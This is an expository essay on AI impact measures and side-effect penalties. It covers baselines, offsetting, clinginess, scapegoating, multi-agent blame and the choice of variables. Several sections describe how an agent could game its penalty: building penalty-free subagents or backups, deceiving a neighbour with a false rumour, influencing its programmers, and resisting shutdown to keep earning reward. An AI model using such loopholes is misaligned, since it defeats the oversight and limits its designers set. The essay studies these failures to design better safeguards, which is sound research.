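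The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of walking into the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should let the vase break when this would have happened anyway, and should not break it otherwise. Comparing probabilities can't express this requirement, so the baseline has to be the counterfactual outcome for the same occasion. In a simulator, one can rerun the episode with the same random numbers. It is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, as Krakovna and colleagues concede, because nobody can observe the same case twice.

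Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) tried a penalty whose total depends on how far from the baseline the agent ends up. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, each step's penalty is the change in the distance from the baseline, so the intermediate terms cancel when the penalties are summed. Naiff and Goel give the total over T steps as γᵀ times the final distance. In Griffin et al.'s gridworlds, the agents avoided side effects and still completed their tasks. A temporary disturbance adds nothing to the total, which suits an agent that has to open a door and close it again, but would also allow an agent to strip the neighbour's house for a month and then rebuild it. Because of the factor γᵀ, an agent can also shrink its penalty by taking longer. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a given final distance is 0.90 of its full value after 10 steps but only 0.37 after 100.

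### Closing a door one has opened

Krakovna at first preferred the stepwise baseline because it discourages all offsetting. The 2020 paper gives a case where offsetting is desirable. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose R is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if not, and the stepwise penalty uses rollouts. Opening the door incurs a penalty of 1, because the vase will break if the agent then does nothing. The baseline then includes the broken vase, so the agent can leave without further penalty. Closing the door would not remove the first penalty, and a measure that counts every change would add another 1 for saving the vase. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, it has a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

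Krakovna describes a similar case with worse consequences, in which a self-driving car accelerates on a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. With rollouts, the stepwise penalty for hitting the pedestrian applies to the decision to accelerate. Once the car is moving, it runs the light by default, so stopping would count as a deviation.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect is a means to the task's goal or the goal itself. The agent opens the door to get to the shop, so it should close the door again. Keeping the vase on the conveyor belt intact is the goal of the task, so the agent should leave it intact. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction, because the stepwise one discourages both kinds of offsetting and inaction from the start encourages both.

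Krakovna proposed keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and putting the distinction into the reward. The agent would get a reward in every state where the task remains done. In the house example, suppose it earns 1 for each of the 20 steps that the house stands. Keeping the house is then worth 20 − 36μ, and demolishing it after one step is worth 1 − 1.8μ, so the agent keeps it whenever μ is below about 0.56. But the reward protects only what the designer includes in it. Here it doesn't cover the family's use of the house, so locking them out is worth 20 − 20μ, which is better than leaving them in peace at every positive μ.

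Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after completing the task has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that researchers need a new baseline that discourages the agent from undoing the task's consequences but allows it to undo the means it used. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences, but this has the difficulties already described with exempting them.

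In the interview, Krakovna agreed that nobody could list every good consequence of something like a cancer cure in a reward function. One alternative was to reset the baseline whenever the agent completes a task. The new baseline would then include the finished house, and demolishing it would score 1.8. The designer would still need rollouts at each reset. Otherwise, the agent could finish with the door open, and the open door would become part of the new baseline. Krakovna called such fixes "a bit hacky" and considered the choice of baseline an open problem.

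Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window of time and compares its plan with inaction only during that window. The agent then has a reason to close the door on its way out, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They consider old changes more dangerous to undo because other people have since made decisions that depend on them. For example, a family may have sold its car or changed schools because of where the new house stands. The compromise seems sensible for doors and houses, but the designer must also guess how long the window should be, and the comparison omits any harm that appears after the window ends.

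### When doing nothing causes a crash

All this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but if an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car leaves the road at the next bend. The stepwise baseline then compares every action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. A baseline of inaction from the start is safer if the car was parked when the agent took over, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a human may hand over control at full speed.

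A designer could replace ∅ with a policy that keeps the car on the road, but choosing such a policy takes expert knowledge of each task, which brings back much of the work that an impact measure was supposed to save. Using a policy chosen because it is safe also changes the baseline from what happens by default to what ought to happen. Krakovna and colleagues intended the baseline to represent the default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it did not cause.

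### An agent that ties its own hands

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong found that some of these penalties are inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. His example penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue some other goal. A robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized for changes in its ability to reach a red button, which earns it no reward.

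Suppose, for example, reaching either button after n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ. The blue button is eight steps away, so the trip is worth 0.43. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it and finishes seven steps away. As it approaches, its ability to press the red button rises from 0.9⁷ to 0.9³, then falls back by the same amount. The penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or 0.50, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

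Now suppose the robot bars itself from moving south for the next 14 turns, and that doing so takes no time. The last step to the red button is a step south, so the earliest it could press that button is turn 15, wherever it stands on its route. This incurs a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or 0.27. After that, walking past the red button adds no further penalty, and the trip is worth 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16. The robot therefore gives up an ability it was never going to use, solely to change which options count in the penalty. Armstrong showed that the starting-state baseline and inaction from the start allow the same trick.

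In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) traced the fault to the deviation measure. The penalty depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, so the agent can lower the penalty by making some of those actions unavailable. A penalty that compares only states, such as whether the neighbour's house is standing, works like an ordinary reward. Even with the stepwise baseline, it depends only on the current and previous states, so the agent gains nothing by limiting its own actions.

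Armstrong added that the distinction is partly a matter of notation. Instead of removing "go south" from the robot's list of actions, a modeller can describe a new state of the world in which going south has no effect. The robot then counts as consistent but behaves the same way. A commenter questioned whether a free action of this kind could exist outside the model, and gave the example of an agent that breaks its own legs.

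### Learning what the world does by itself

The stepwise baseline requires a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, proposed learning this separately. One network would learn the world's passive dynamics, f, and another would learn the agent's contribution, g, so that

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ) + g(Sₜ, Aₜ).

A designer could then penalise g directly. Krueger left open whether the plus sign means mixing the two predictions' probabilities or adding samples from them, but thought adding samples would usually make the most sense.

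Commenters on the proposal doubted that this would be enough. The proposal needs a representation of the world in which addition is meaningful and small numbers correspond to small changes. It also measures only the effect on the next step, but the effects that matter may take years to appear. Krueger shared these worries and added that a poor representation could miss hidden or long-term effects, such as the effects of other agents that the system creates, and that there was no theory of when the two networks would learn the right division.

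The house network shows how the division can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain the four options equally often, and the designer trains g to be as small as possible on average. The neighbour's house stands in 74.25 per cent of cases, so f learns 0.7425 as the natural course of events. Doing nothing then has a "contribution" of about +0.25, because the house is more likely to stand than it is on average. Causal strength had the same fault, with the agent's own habits setting the standard. Requiring g to be zero for the null action corrects this, but it also brings back the stepwise baseline.

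In the discussion, Krueger came to prefer a different scheme, in which the agent learns how large its influence could be while a penalty keeps its actual influence small. This raises the question of how an agent can learn what a drastic action would do without trying one. Krueger replied that people do this by using a predictive model of the world.

### Freezing the world for later

In Arbital's example, an agent builds a weather-control system during one task so that its later tasks disturb the weather less. This is a problem of baselines. Suppose R counts changed outcomes and the agent has 100 more actions to take. Each action re-randomizes the weather, which adds 0.5 to R compared with doing nothing at that step, or 50 in all. A machine that makes it rain every day adds 0.5 only once, when the agent switches it on. After that, it rains whatever the agent does, so the weather adds nothing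 more.

The machine lowers the agent's measured impact because the baseline moves. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the comparison world keeps its natural weather, and constant rain matches that weather no better or worse than weather redrawn at random. The machine would then help only if the agent could make it reproduce the weather that would have occurred. Resetting the baseline for each new task restores the incentive, because the machine already exists when the next task begins and is therefore part of the new baseline.

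Comparing probabilities also removes the incentive in this case, as long as the agent can't forecast the weather. The 100 re-tosses then score 0 and the machine scores 0.5. For anything it can forecast, the agent still has a reason to make the world less sensitive before it starts its next job. That world includes the people who assign the jobs, and Arbital notes that an agent planning across tasks may try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

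A designer could tell the agent to ignore later tasks when it plans the current one. The agent would then have no reason to build the weather machine, but it would also have no reason to avoid building something harmless today that makes its next task far more disruptive.

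## Other agents in the network

So far, only one agent in the house network has made decisions. In a real town, the neighbour, the family and the timber merchant all react to what it does, and other machines may too. Each of their choices is a node in the graph, and many of these nodes are downstream of the agent's action. A designer has to decide whether the effects of those choices count as part of the agent's impact.

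Suppose the neighbour envies the new house and pulls down their own to build a grander one. This happens with probability 0.3 after b and never after ∅. The neighbour's old house then stands with probability 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 after b, so R includes 0.297 for a demolition that the agent neither carried out nor wanted. A do-nothing baseline removes the agent's incentive to stop people from doing what they would have done anyway, but the agent still has a reason to stop them from reacting to its actions.

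### Clinginess and scapegoating

An agent that is penalized for changes other people cause may try to prevent them, a fault Alexander Turner called clinginess. *Worrying about the Vase*, an earlier post, proposed penalizing every change to an object unless the change was on a list of allowed changes. Such an agent might avoid breaking vases but also stop people from breaking them. A commenter on the post thought this was the proposal's most damning flaw, because a safeguard should do no harm when added to an AI whose aims are already good, and this one would make the AI try to reduce everybody's impact.

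In 2018 Turner tried to work out which effects an agent is responsible for. His setting is a stochastic game, in which several agents act at each turn and the next state depends on all their actions and on chance. H is the human (or all humans) and M is the machine, with policies π_H and π_M. He writes effects(π_H, π_M) for the set of immediate and long-term side effects that follow if they carry out these policies. A policy marked :t runs for the first t turns and does nothing afterwards.

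If each of them acts only once, the usual comparison is enough. The penalty covers

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅).

Over many turns, H can react to M. Turner writes π_H|π_M for what H would do after observing M carry out its policy, and uses it on both sides:

effects(π_H|π_M, π_M) − effects(π_H|π_M, ∅).

In the second term, M does nothing, but H behaves as if M had acted. The effects of H's reactions are therefore in both sets and cancel.

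This works only if earlier actions don't change what later ones can do. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, which puts it within H's reach, and H decides to break it. In the second term H still swings, but M never pushed the vase, so H misses. The breakage is then in the first set only, and M gets the penalty for H's decision. Turner's remedy is to compare one turn at a time:

effects(π_H:t, π_M:t) − effects(π_H:t, π_M:t−1).

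For the turn when M pushes the vase, both simulations stop before H swings, so only the push counts. For the turn when H breaks it, M has already pushed the vase in both simulations, so the breakage doesn't count. If M knocks a vase off a table and then catches it, a simulation that stops halfway shows the vase smashing, which never actually happens. Turner therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time, when M completes its plan. The number of simulations grows with the number of turns but not with the number of people.

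In the house network, this method leaves out the envious neighbour's demolition, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose the agent falsely tells the neighbour that the old house is full of dry rot. The neighbour then pulls the house down with probability 0.9, and the agent collects the discarded timber.

| Plan | Chance that the neighbour's house stands | Penalised change, counting people's reactions | Penalised change, leaving them out |
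|---|---|---|---|
| Build with bought timber | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0 |
| The same, but hide the neighbour's tools | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread the rumour, build with the discarded timber | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0 |
| Strip the neighbour's house | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An agent penalised for people's reactions hides the tools, while an agent whose penalty excludes those reactions spreads the rumour if that saves money on timber. Turner called the second fault scapegoating, and thought that reducing one fault in an impact measure might mean accepting more of the other.

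Turner's solution assumes that people's choices are their own. He granted that this may not be literally true, since brains obey the laws of physics just as vases do, but he thought the assumption useful for protecting human autonomy. The assumption fails to the extent that the agent can manipulate people. Turner knew of no way to distinguish, without making value judgments, between an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and one that does something after which the person decides to break it. He became slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution.

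One commenter liked the turn-by-turn comparison but thought the incentive to manipulate people could be very bad. They also doubted that counting people's reactions must lead to clinginess, because putting people in stasis is a large effect. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting. In the table, hiding the tools carries no penalty because no variable on the list represents the neighbour's freedom to rebuild.

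The same commenter suggested replacing H with the whole environment, since machines and natural processes react as well. That would go too far if it excused every reaction, because the agent could then set off a landslide without the damage counting toward its impact. Someone has to decide which nodes count as agents, because the graph doesn't mark them.

### Measuring what passes through other agents

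More recent work can at least quantify the two kinds of effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of changing one action into two parts. The first is the effect of having all the agents respond later as if the action had been different, while leaving the action itself unchanged. The second is the rest of the total effect, which passes through the state of the world. With one machine action and one human response, this second part is a numerical version of Turner's many-turn comparison.

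Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI assistant. The clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had used vasopressors instead, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 0.37 of this comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 0.45 from the patient's changed condition. If the clinician could not have predicted the AI's responses, they suggest assigning the clinician 73.5 per cent of the blame instead of all of it.

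This division relies on assumptions about the noise terms that data cannot confirm, and the researchers concede that such assumptions often fail in practice. It also doesn't separate persuasion from deceit. If the neighbour pulls the house down, the effect passes through the neighbour's decision, regardless of whether the dry rot was real.

### The backup problem

Armstrong noticed that two agents can also escape the penalty without influencing people. Suppose two building robots are told to build the family's house from the neighbour's timber, and each takes half. The neighbour's house collapses if it loses half its timber. If one robot fails to start, the other does the whole job in 98 per cent of cases, and in the other 2 per cent nothing happens.

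The first robot calculates that if it did nothing, the new house would exist with probability 0.98 instead of 1, the neighbour's house would stand with probability 0.0198 instead of 0, and the family would have a home with probability 0.884 instead of 0.9. The second robot's calculation is the same.

| Comparison | Measured impact |
|---|---|
| First robot idle, second takes over | 0.056 |
| Second robot idle, first takes over | 0.056 |
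| Both idle | 2.79 |

If each robot gets a reward of 0.5 for its half of the job and μ is 1, each gains about 0.44 by doing its half. A single robot that got a reward of 1 for the whole job would net 1 − 2.79 = −1.79, so it would do nothing.

These low scores are correct only if the other robot really would take over. A robot that reconsidered after seeing its partner fail would face the full penalty of 2.79μ alone, and might refuse to take over. But operators who want a reliable system are likely to program the takeover in. An agent can also arrange a takeover itself by building a backup during one task. The backup adds no impact during that task, because the two together do what the agent would have done alone. On the next task, each of them measures its own impact as almost zero. A designer could make the agent consider such effects on later tasks, but this would also restore its reason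 to build the weather-control machine.

### When either cause would have been enough

Both robots are applying what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, and gives the standard counterexample. An arsonist drops a match in a forest at the same time as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing either one would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

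Definitions of responsibility can have the same gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes how one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to prevent the collision by braking. If people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented, the driver is not responsible. By that standard, neither robot is responsible for the neighbour's house, except in the 2 per cent of cases where the other would have failed.

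Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation was designed for cases like the forest fire. Roughly, a set of events is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the outcome actually happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, changing the events would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller set of events meets the second condition.

The third condition excludes irrelevant events, so "dropping a match and sneezing" isn't a cause of the fire. The versions of the theory differ in which contingencies they allow. In the earlier version, one may suppose that the lightning didn't strike. The fire then depends on the match, so the match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Since the lightning did strike,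 changing the match alone makes no difference, and only the match and lightning together are a cause.

For the robots, the earlier version makes each one a cause of the neighbour's loss, and the later version makes the pair a cause. If the second robot had only stood by while the first did everything, the first would be the cause under both versions, because both allow the second robot's inaction to be held fixed. To grade responsibility, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a rule of Halpern's that divides 1 by the total number of variables in the cause and the contingency. In the forest fire, the cause has two parts and needs no contingency, so the match and the lightning each have a responsibility of 1/2. A designer could assign each robot half of the joint impact, or about 1.4, and with μ = 1 neither would go ahead.

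The difficulty is the number of contingencies. With 30 other yes-or-no variables, the earlier version allows each to be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, for a total of 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion. The later version allows each to be left alone or held at its actual value, for a total of 2³⁰, or about a billion. An algorithm need not try them all, but Armstrong's list had twenty billion variables rather than 30. The theory also applies to one completed course of events, so an agent that is still planning would have to repeat the search for every plan and every likely setting of the noise terms.

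### Sharing out a joint effect

Turner guessed that a better solution to clinginess might use something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among agents. Each agent's share is the average change in the result when it joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the rule to outcomes that depend on chance.

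In Mu and Najib's example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had tried to brake, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. If both had tried, the chance of a crash would have been 0.12. To find each driver's contribution, Mu and Najib add the drivers one at a time. Drivers already added act as they actually did, and the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely. If the first driver is added first, the chance of a crash rises from 0.12 to 0.6. If the first driver is added second, it rises from 0.2 to 1. The first driver's responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The second driver's is 0.24, because braking would have been less likely to stop that car. The two shares add up to 0.88, which is all of the avoidable risk.

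It is an advantage for the agents' shares to add up to their combined effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator and found that the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI could differ from their combined effect by as much as 95 per cent. Their own method also uses the Shapley value, and its shares always add up to the combined effect.

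Armstrong and Levinstein's simpler remedy for a group of low-impact AIs with a large joint impact is to make each AI indifferent to the others. If this means that each robot calculates as if the other did not exist, then each measures the full impact of its own work, which solves the backup problem. But suppose the neighbour's house rests on two walls, either of which can hold it up, and each robot removes one. The table gives each robot's score for the loss of the neighbour's house, which is 0.99 for the pair.

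| Rule | Either robot's work is enough | The work of both is needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for comparison | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Other robot assumed absent | 0.99 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Armstrong and Levinstein use the zero in the middle row in an example where a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each considers only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser lacks a coordinate and misses, so a correct answer has little impact. Both AIs therefore provide correct answers and together save the Earth, which neither would have done alone.

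The trick stops working if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each must act as if the other were off while watching it move. A low-impact requirement that covers only the worlds where Bob is off also leaves Alice free to do anything in the others. "Do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" would satisfy it. Armstrong and Levinstein found it hard to exclude such two-part rules, and call the indifference remedy a patch for one issue. In *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong suggests that a robot that is safe when the other AI is off is probably safe in general if its program never refers to the other AI, even implicitly.

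The Shapley value handles both columns but is expensive. Mu and Najib prove that their shares need only a polynomial amount of memory, but the algorithm goes through every group of other agents, and with 31 agents that is over a billion groups for each one. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, judge it impractical for a few hundred agents. They study warehouse robots that are harmless alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor divides the joint penalty in proportion to

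R_max + (R − the lowest penalty this robot could have achieved by itself),

where R is the current joint penalty and R_max is the largest possible one. Only features relevant to the side effect may vary, such as the size of a robot's load.

For example, let R and R_max both be 10, and suppose that two robots carry large shelves and a third carries a small box. If either of the first two had carried a smaller load, the penalty would have fallen to 4, but the third could not have lowered it. The formula still gives the third robot 2.4, almost a quarter of the penalty, and gives the first two 3.8 each. The same R_max term makes the formula work for the backup problem, where the two builders share the penalty equally because neither could have lowered it alone. However, the monitor must start with a definition of side effects and a measure of how bad they are. Mu and Najib's rule likewise takes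 as input the outcome that the drivers should have avoided.

Equal sharing could also let an agent reduce its own penalty by building more robots, unless their shares count as its own. If it builds 99 robots interchangeable with itself, the impact of 2.79 is split 100 ways and its share is 0.028.

### Building an agent without the penalty

Armstrong explored a more direct version of this loophole in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He reuses the robot from the last section, which is rewarded for reaching the blue button and penalised for changes in its ability to reach the red one, a simple form of the attainable-utility penalty. Here the robot can also assemble three nearby pieces into a subagent, a second robot that can do everything the first can. The reward comes when either robot reaches the blue button.

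The penalty fails completely with the stepwise baseline, which is what would happen if the robot skipped only its latest action. The robot programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so there is no penalty. Afterwards, the robot does nothing forever, which is also the baseline action, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

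Inaction rollouts, which predict both futures by assuming the robot does nothing from then on, make this harder. Armstrong first proposed a subagent that preserves the robot's abilities as long as the robot follows the policy used in the rollout, and acts freely otherwise. A commenter pointed out that this fails when that policy is to do nothing, because the robot is then following it in reality too. Armstrong corrected the post. He thought the version with inaction rollouts behaves like inaction from the start once the subagent exists, but the commenter disputed that the two baselines are the same.

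When the baseline is inaction from the start, the result depends on the deviation measure. Suppose the robot starts eight turns from the red button, so its initial ability, measured as before, is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes right next to the red one, where the robot's ability would be 0.9. If the penalty covers gains in ability, the robot takes a long detour to avoid the penalty.

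A subagent can take the short route. When it passes the red button, the robot is still eight turns away, so the robot's measured ability to get the button pressed stays at 0.43. Armstrong compares the subagent to a boulder rolling past, because it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the robot's measured ability would rise to 0.9.

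The subagent still isn't completely free. If the only short route crosses the red button, the robot could get the button pressed just by waiting. The robot's measured ability to get it pressed would rise as the subagent approached, so the subagent has to go the long way. The original penalty kept the robot from gaining the power to press the red button, but with a subagent it only prevents the button from being pressed.

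Penalizing losses of ability is more robust. In one variant, the robot can make a mobile subagent only by giving away its own legs. Without legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs the penalty unless the subagent obeys its orders. An obedient subagent is in effect an extension of the robot, so the restriction still holds.

| Baseline | Changes in ability that the penalty covers | Effect of a subagent |
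|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Defeats the penalty |
| Inaction from the start | Gains only | Weakens it: the pair can gain power but not use it to press the red button |
| Inaction from the start | Losses only | Leaves it intact |
| Inaction from the start | Gains and losses | Can weaken it, but the subagent must keep the robot's ability at its baseline level |

The last row requires a delicate arrangement, such as a subagent that stays close to the red button and would press it on request, but only after exactly the right delay. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but always carries a bank card. A real penalty with many goals would impose many such conditions, though a powerful agent would also have more ways to meet them. In Armstrong's extreme case, the subagent locks the original robot inside itself and promises to obey it in circumstances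 that will never arise.

Penalties on the state of the world work better. Suppose the agent builds a second robot that strips the neighbour's house a week later. Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent did nothing from the start captures the loss, because that world has no second robot. A stepwise baseline captures it only if the rollout from the time the robot is built includes what the robot will do.

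In the comments, one reader asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and said it depends partly on Carl's age. Another replied that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement. The first reader had also considered removing the baseline term from the penalty, so that it would cover whatever the robot could get done with the subagent's help. But the formula treats people and subagents alike, so that penalty would also grow whenever a person in the environment became good at reaching the red button. Closing the subagent loophole this way would therefore make the agent clingy towards people, because it would have a reason to stop them.

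## Which variables count, and measures based on what remains possible

The scores for the house network are sums of changes in four variables, but a modeller could describe the same town with different ones. Suppose the neighbour's house has 1,000 bricks, and the modeller replaces N with one variable per brick. The bricks stand or fall together, so the new network allows the same outcomes with the same probabilities. But stripping the house now changes 1,000 variables by 0.99 each, and the summed difference from doing nothing rises from 2.79 to 991.8.

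In this case the new description makes a harm look worse. Others make it look trivial, or better than the alternative.

| Variables used for the two houses | b (bought timber) | s (stripped timber) | l (build, then lock out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and N | 1.8 | 2.79 | 1.0 |
| H, and 1,000 bricks of the neighbour's house | 1.8 | 991.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 bricks of the new house, and N | 1,000.8 | 1,001.79 | 1,000 |
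| H, and whether exactly one house is standing | 2.78 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

In the third row, the agent builds nothing unless μ is below about 0.001. At that level, losing the neighbour's house adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, so an agent that can save 0.1 on timber always strips the house. The last row replaces N with a variable that is 1 if exactly one of the two houses is standing. This loses no information, because N can be worked out from H and the new variable. But exactly one house usually stands after ∅ and always after s, whereas both usually stand after b, so stripping the neighbour's house gets a lower penalty than buying timber. Most people would find N the more natural variable, but nothing in the formula favours natural variables.

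Averaging over the variables instead of summing doesn't help, since it divides every score in a row by the same number. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is the same in all four rows, because relabelling outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, but it is 1 for every way of building. To separate b from s, a measure has to treat some outcomes as closer together than others, and in a sum the choice of variables determines which outcomes are closer.

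### Weights, long lists and learned features

The simplest repair is to give each brick a weight of 1/1,000. Someone then has to notice that the bricks belong together, and to decide how much a house matters compared with a family's home or the weather. Size alone is a poor guide to the weights. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing another job. People would want the agent to do this, but an impact penalty discourages it unless the designer has marked the change as good. They also point out that an advanced agent may revise its own features to predict better, in which case the designer no longer controls how finely the model divides the world.

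Armstrong's list of billions of measurements was meant to detect a takeover, which would change a great many of them. It is less useful for ordinary side effects, because the score for demolishing one house still depends on whether the list has no entries for that house, one entry or a thousand.

A system could instead learn its features from data, but a program trained to compress images will mostly represent whatever takes up space and varies in them, which may have little to do with what matters to people. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a method by Shah and colleagues that uses the state in which people have left the world as evidence of their preferences. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people have presumably taken care not to break them. But this method needs a set of features to start with, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points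 out, so it can help choose the weights but not the variables.

Feedback from people has a similar limit. In their 2021 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians because its model ignores the splashing. No weight can correct for a variable missing from the model. They add that an agent may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone minds. It could ask, but people may not understand the features it uses, and finding a representation that suits both the agent and people is largely an open problem.

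Yudkowsky's warning about an agent that learns finer physics suggests a stricter requirement, that distances between states should stay the same when the agent moves from a coarse model to a finer one. If two states differ only in whether the neighbour's house is standing, they should be as far apart after the agent learns about bricks as they were before. Dividing the weight of N among the bricks meets this requirement. But the old model fixes only the total, so it doesn't determine whether the photographs on the neighbour's wall should count as much as one brick or half the house.

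The requirement also doesn't determine how to weight variables that the old model left out. Suppose the agent learns that stripping old timber releases asbestos dust, and adds a variable for the dust to its model. If that variable has a weight of zero, the old distances stay the same, but the agent has no reason to contain the dust. If the weight is positive, someone has to choose how large it is.

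### Whose model?

Designers also have to decide whose model the penalty uses. Their own model leaves out effects they never thought of. The agent's model may include those effects, but the designers then need to know how it divides the world into variables and which arrows connect them, and they can't always learn this by watching the agent.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt study an AI that always chooses what its own causal model predicts to be best. They assume that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. They give two models that agree exactly on the training environment but differ on the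 new patients. One predicts that the first treatment works for 20 per cent of them and the second for 80 per cent, while the other predicts 80 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second. An observer who has only seen the AI treat ordinary patients can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention like this. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in training, or if the observer has seen the AI in several environments. If the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The AI's behaviour also doesn't show whether it considers its own decisions fair, because any behaviour is compatible with a model in which they are perfectly fair.

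These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. The ranges widen if the AI has learned a slightly different goal, and narrow if the observer knows part of the causal structure. If an agent with an impact penalty behaves well in a test town, that doesn't establish how its model would represent the neighbour's house in a new town.

### Turner's case against comparing states

Some researchers concluded that the search for the right variables was a mistake. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that researchers should have asked why people find some events important, rather than how different two states of the world are. An earlier rule of Turner's measured impact by changes in the identities of objects. By that rule, losing your keys, failing a crucial exam, being locked in a room and taking a pill that makes you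 think murder is acceptable all have little impact. Yet they all matter to the person because they change what that person can achieve later.

Turner accepts that an event must make some physical difference to matter, but most physical differences don't matter to anyone. Turner proposes measuring impact as the change in attainable utility, which is how well someone could achieve their goals from that point on. A description of the world, whether in terms of houses or bricks, then needs only enough detail to represent what the person cares about.

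John Wentworth replied in a comment that people's goals also refer to variables in a model, which may not correspond to anything real. Some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI has to preserve the happiness that these people expect the ghosts to have, it can do so by deceiving them. If it has to preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, the instruction has no clear meaning. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which an AI distracts a person who is about to notice that they are driving towards a cliff, because noticing would lower their estimate of what they can achieve. Turner conceded that the formal definitions were not yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

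Daniel Filan objected to analysing what people mean by "impact", and would instead start from situations in which an AI might do too much and look for what they have in common. Turner answered that the choice was mostly about how to present the ideas, and that discussions of test cases tend to mix up different safety problems. An advantage of Filan's approach is that a failed case counts against a definition even if the definition matches what people mean by "impact". Wentworth's objection matters more here because it again raises the problem of whose model to use, now with the affected person's model in place of the agent's.

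### Reachable states

Researchers had already begun to build measures from what remains possible, using the agent's own abilities because those are easier to calculate than people's. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* first defines how easily an agent in state x can reach state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the policy π takes to get there and γ is at most 1. The value is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest penalty based on this, 1 − R(actual state; baseline state), is already at its maximum after any irreversible change. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

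d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max{0, R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s)},

where |S| is the number of states.

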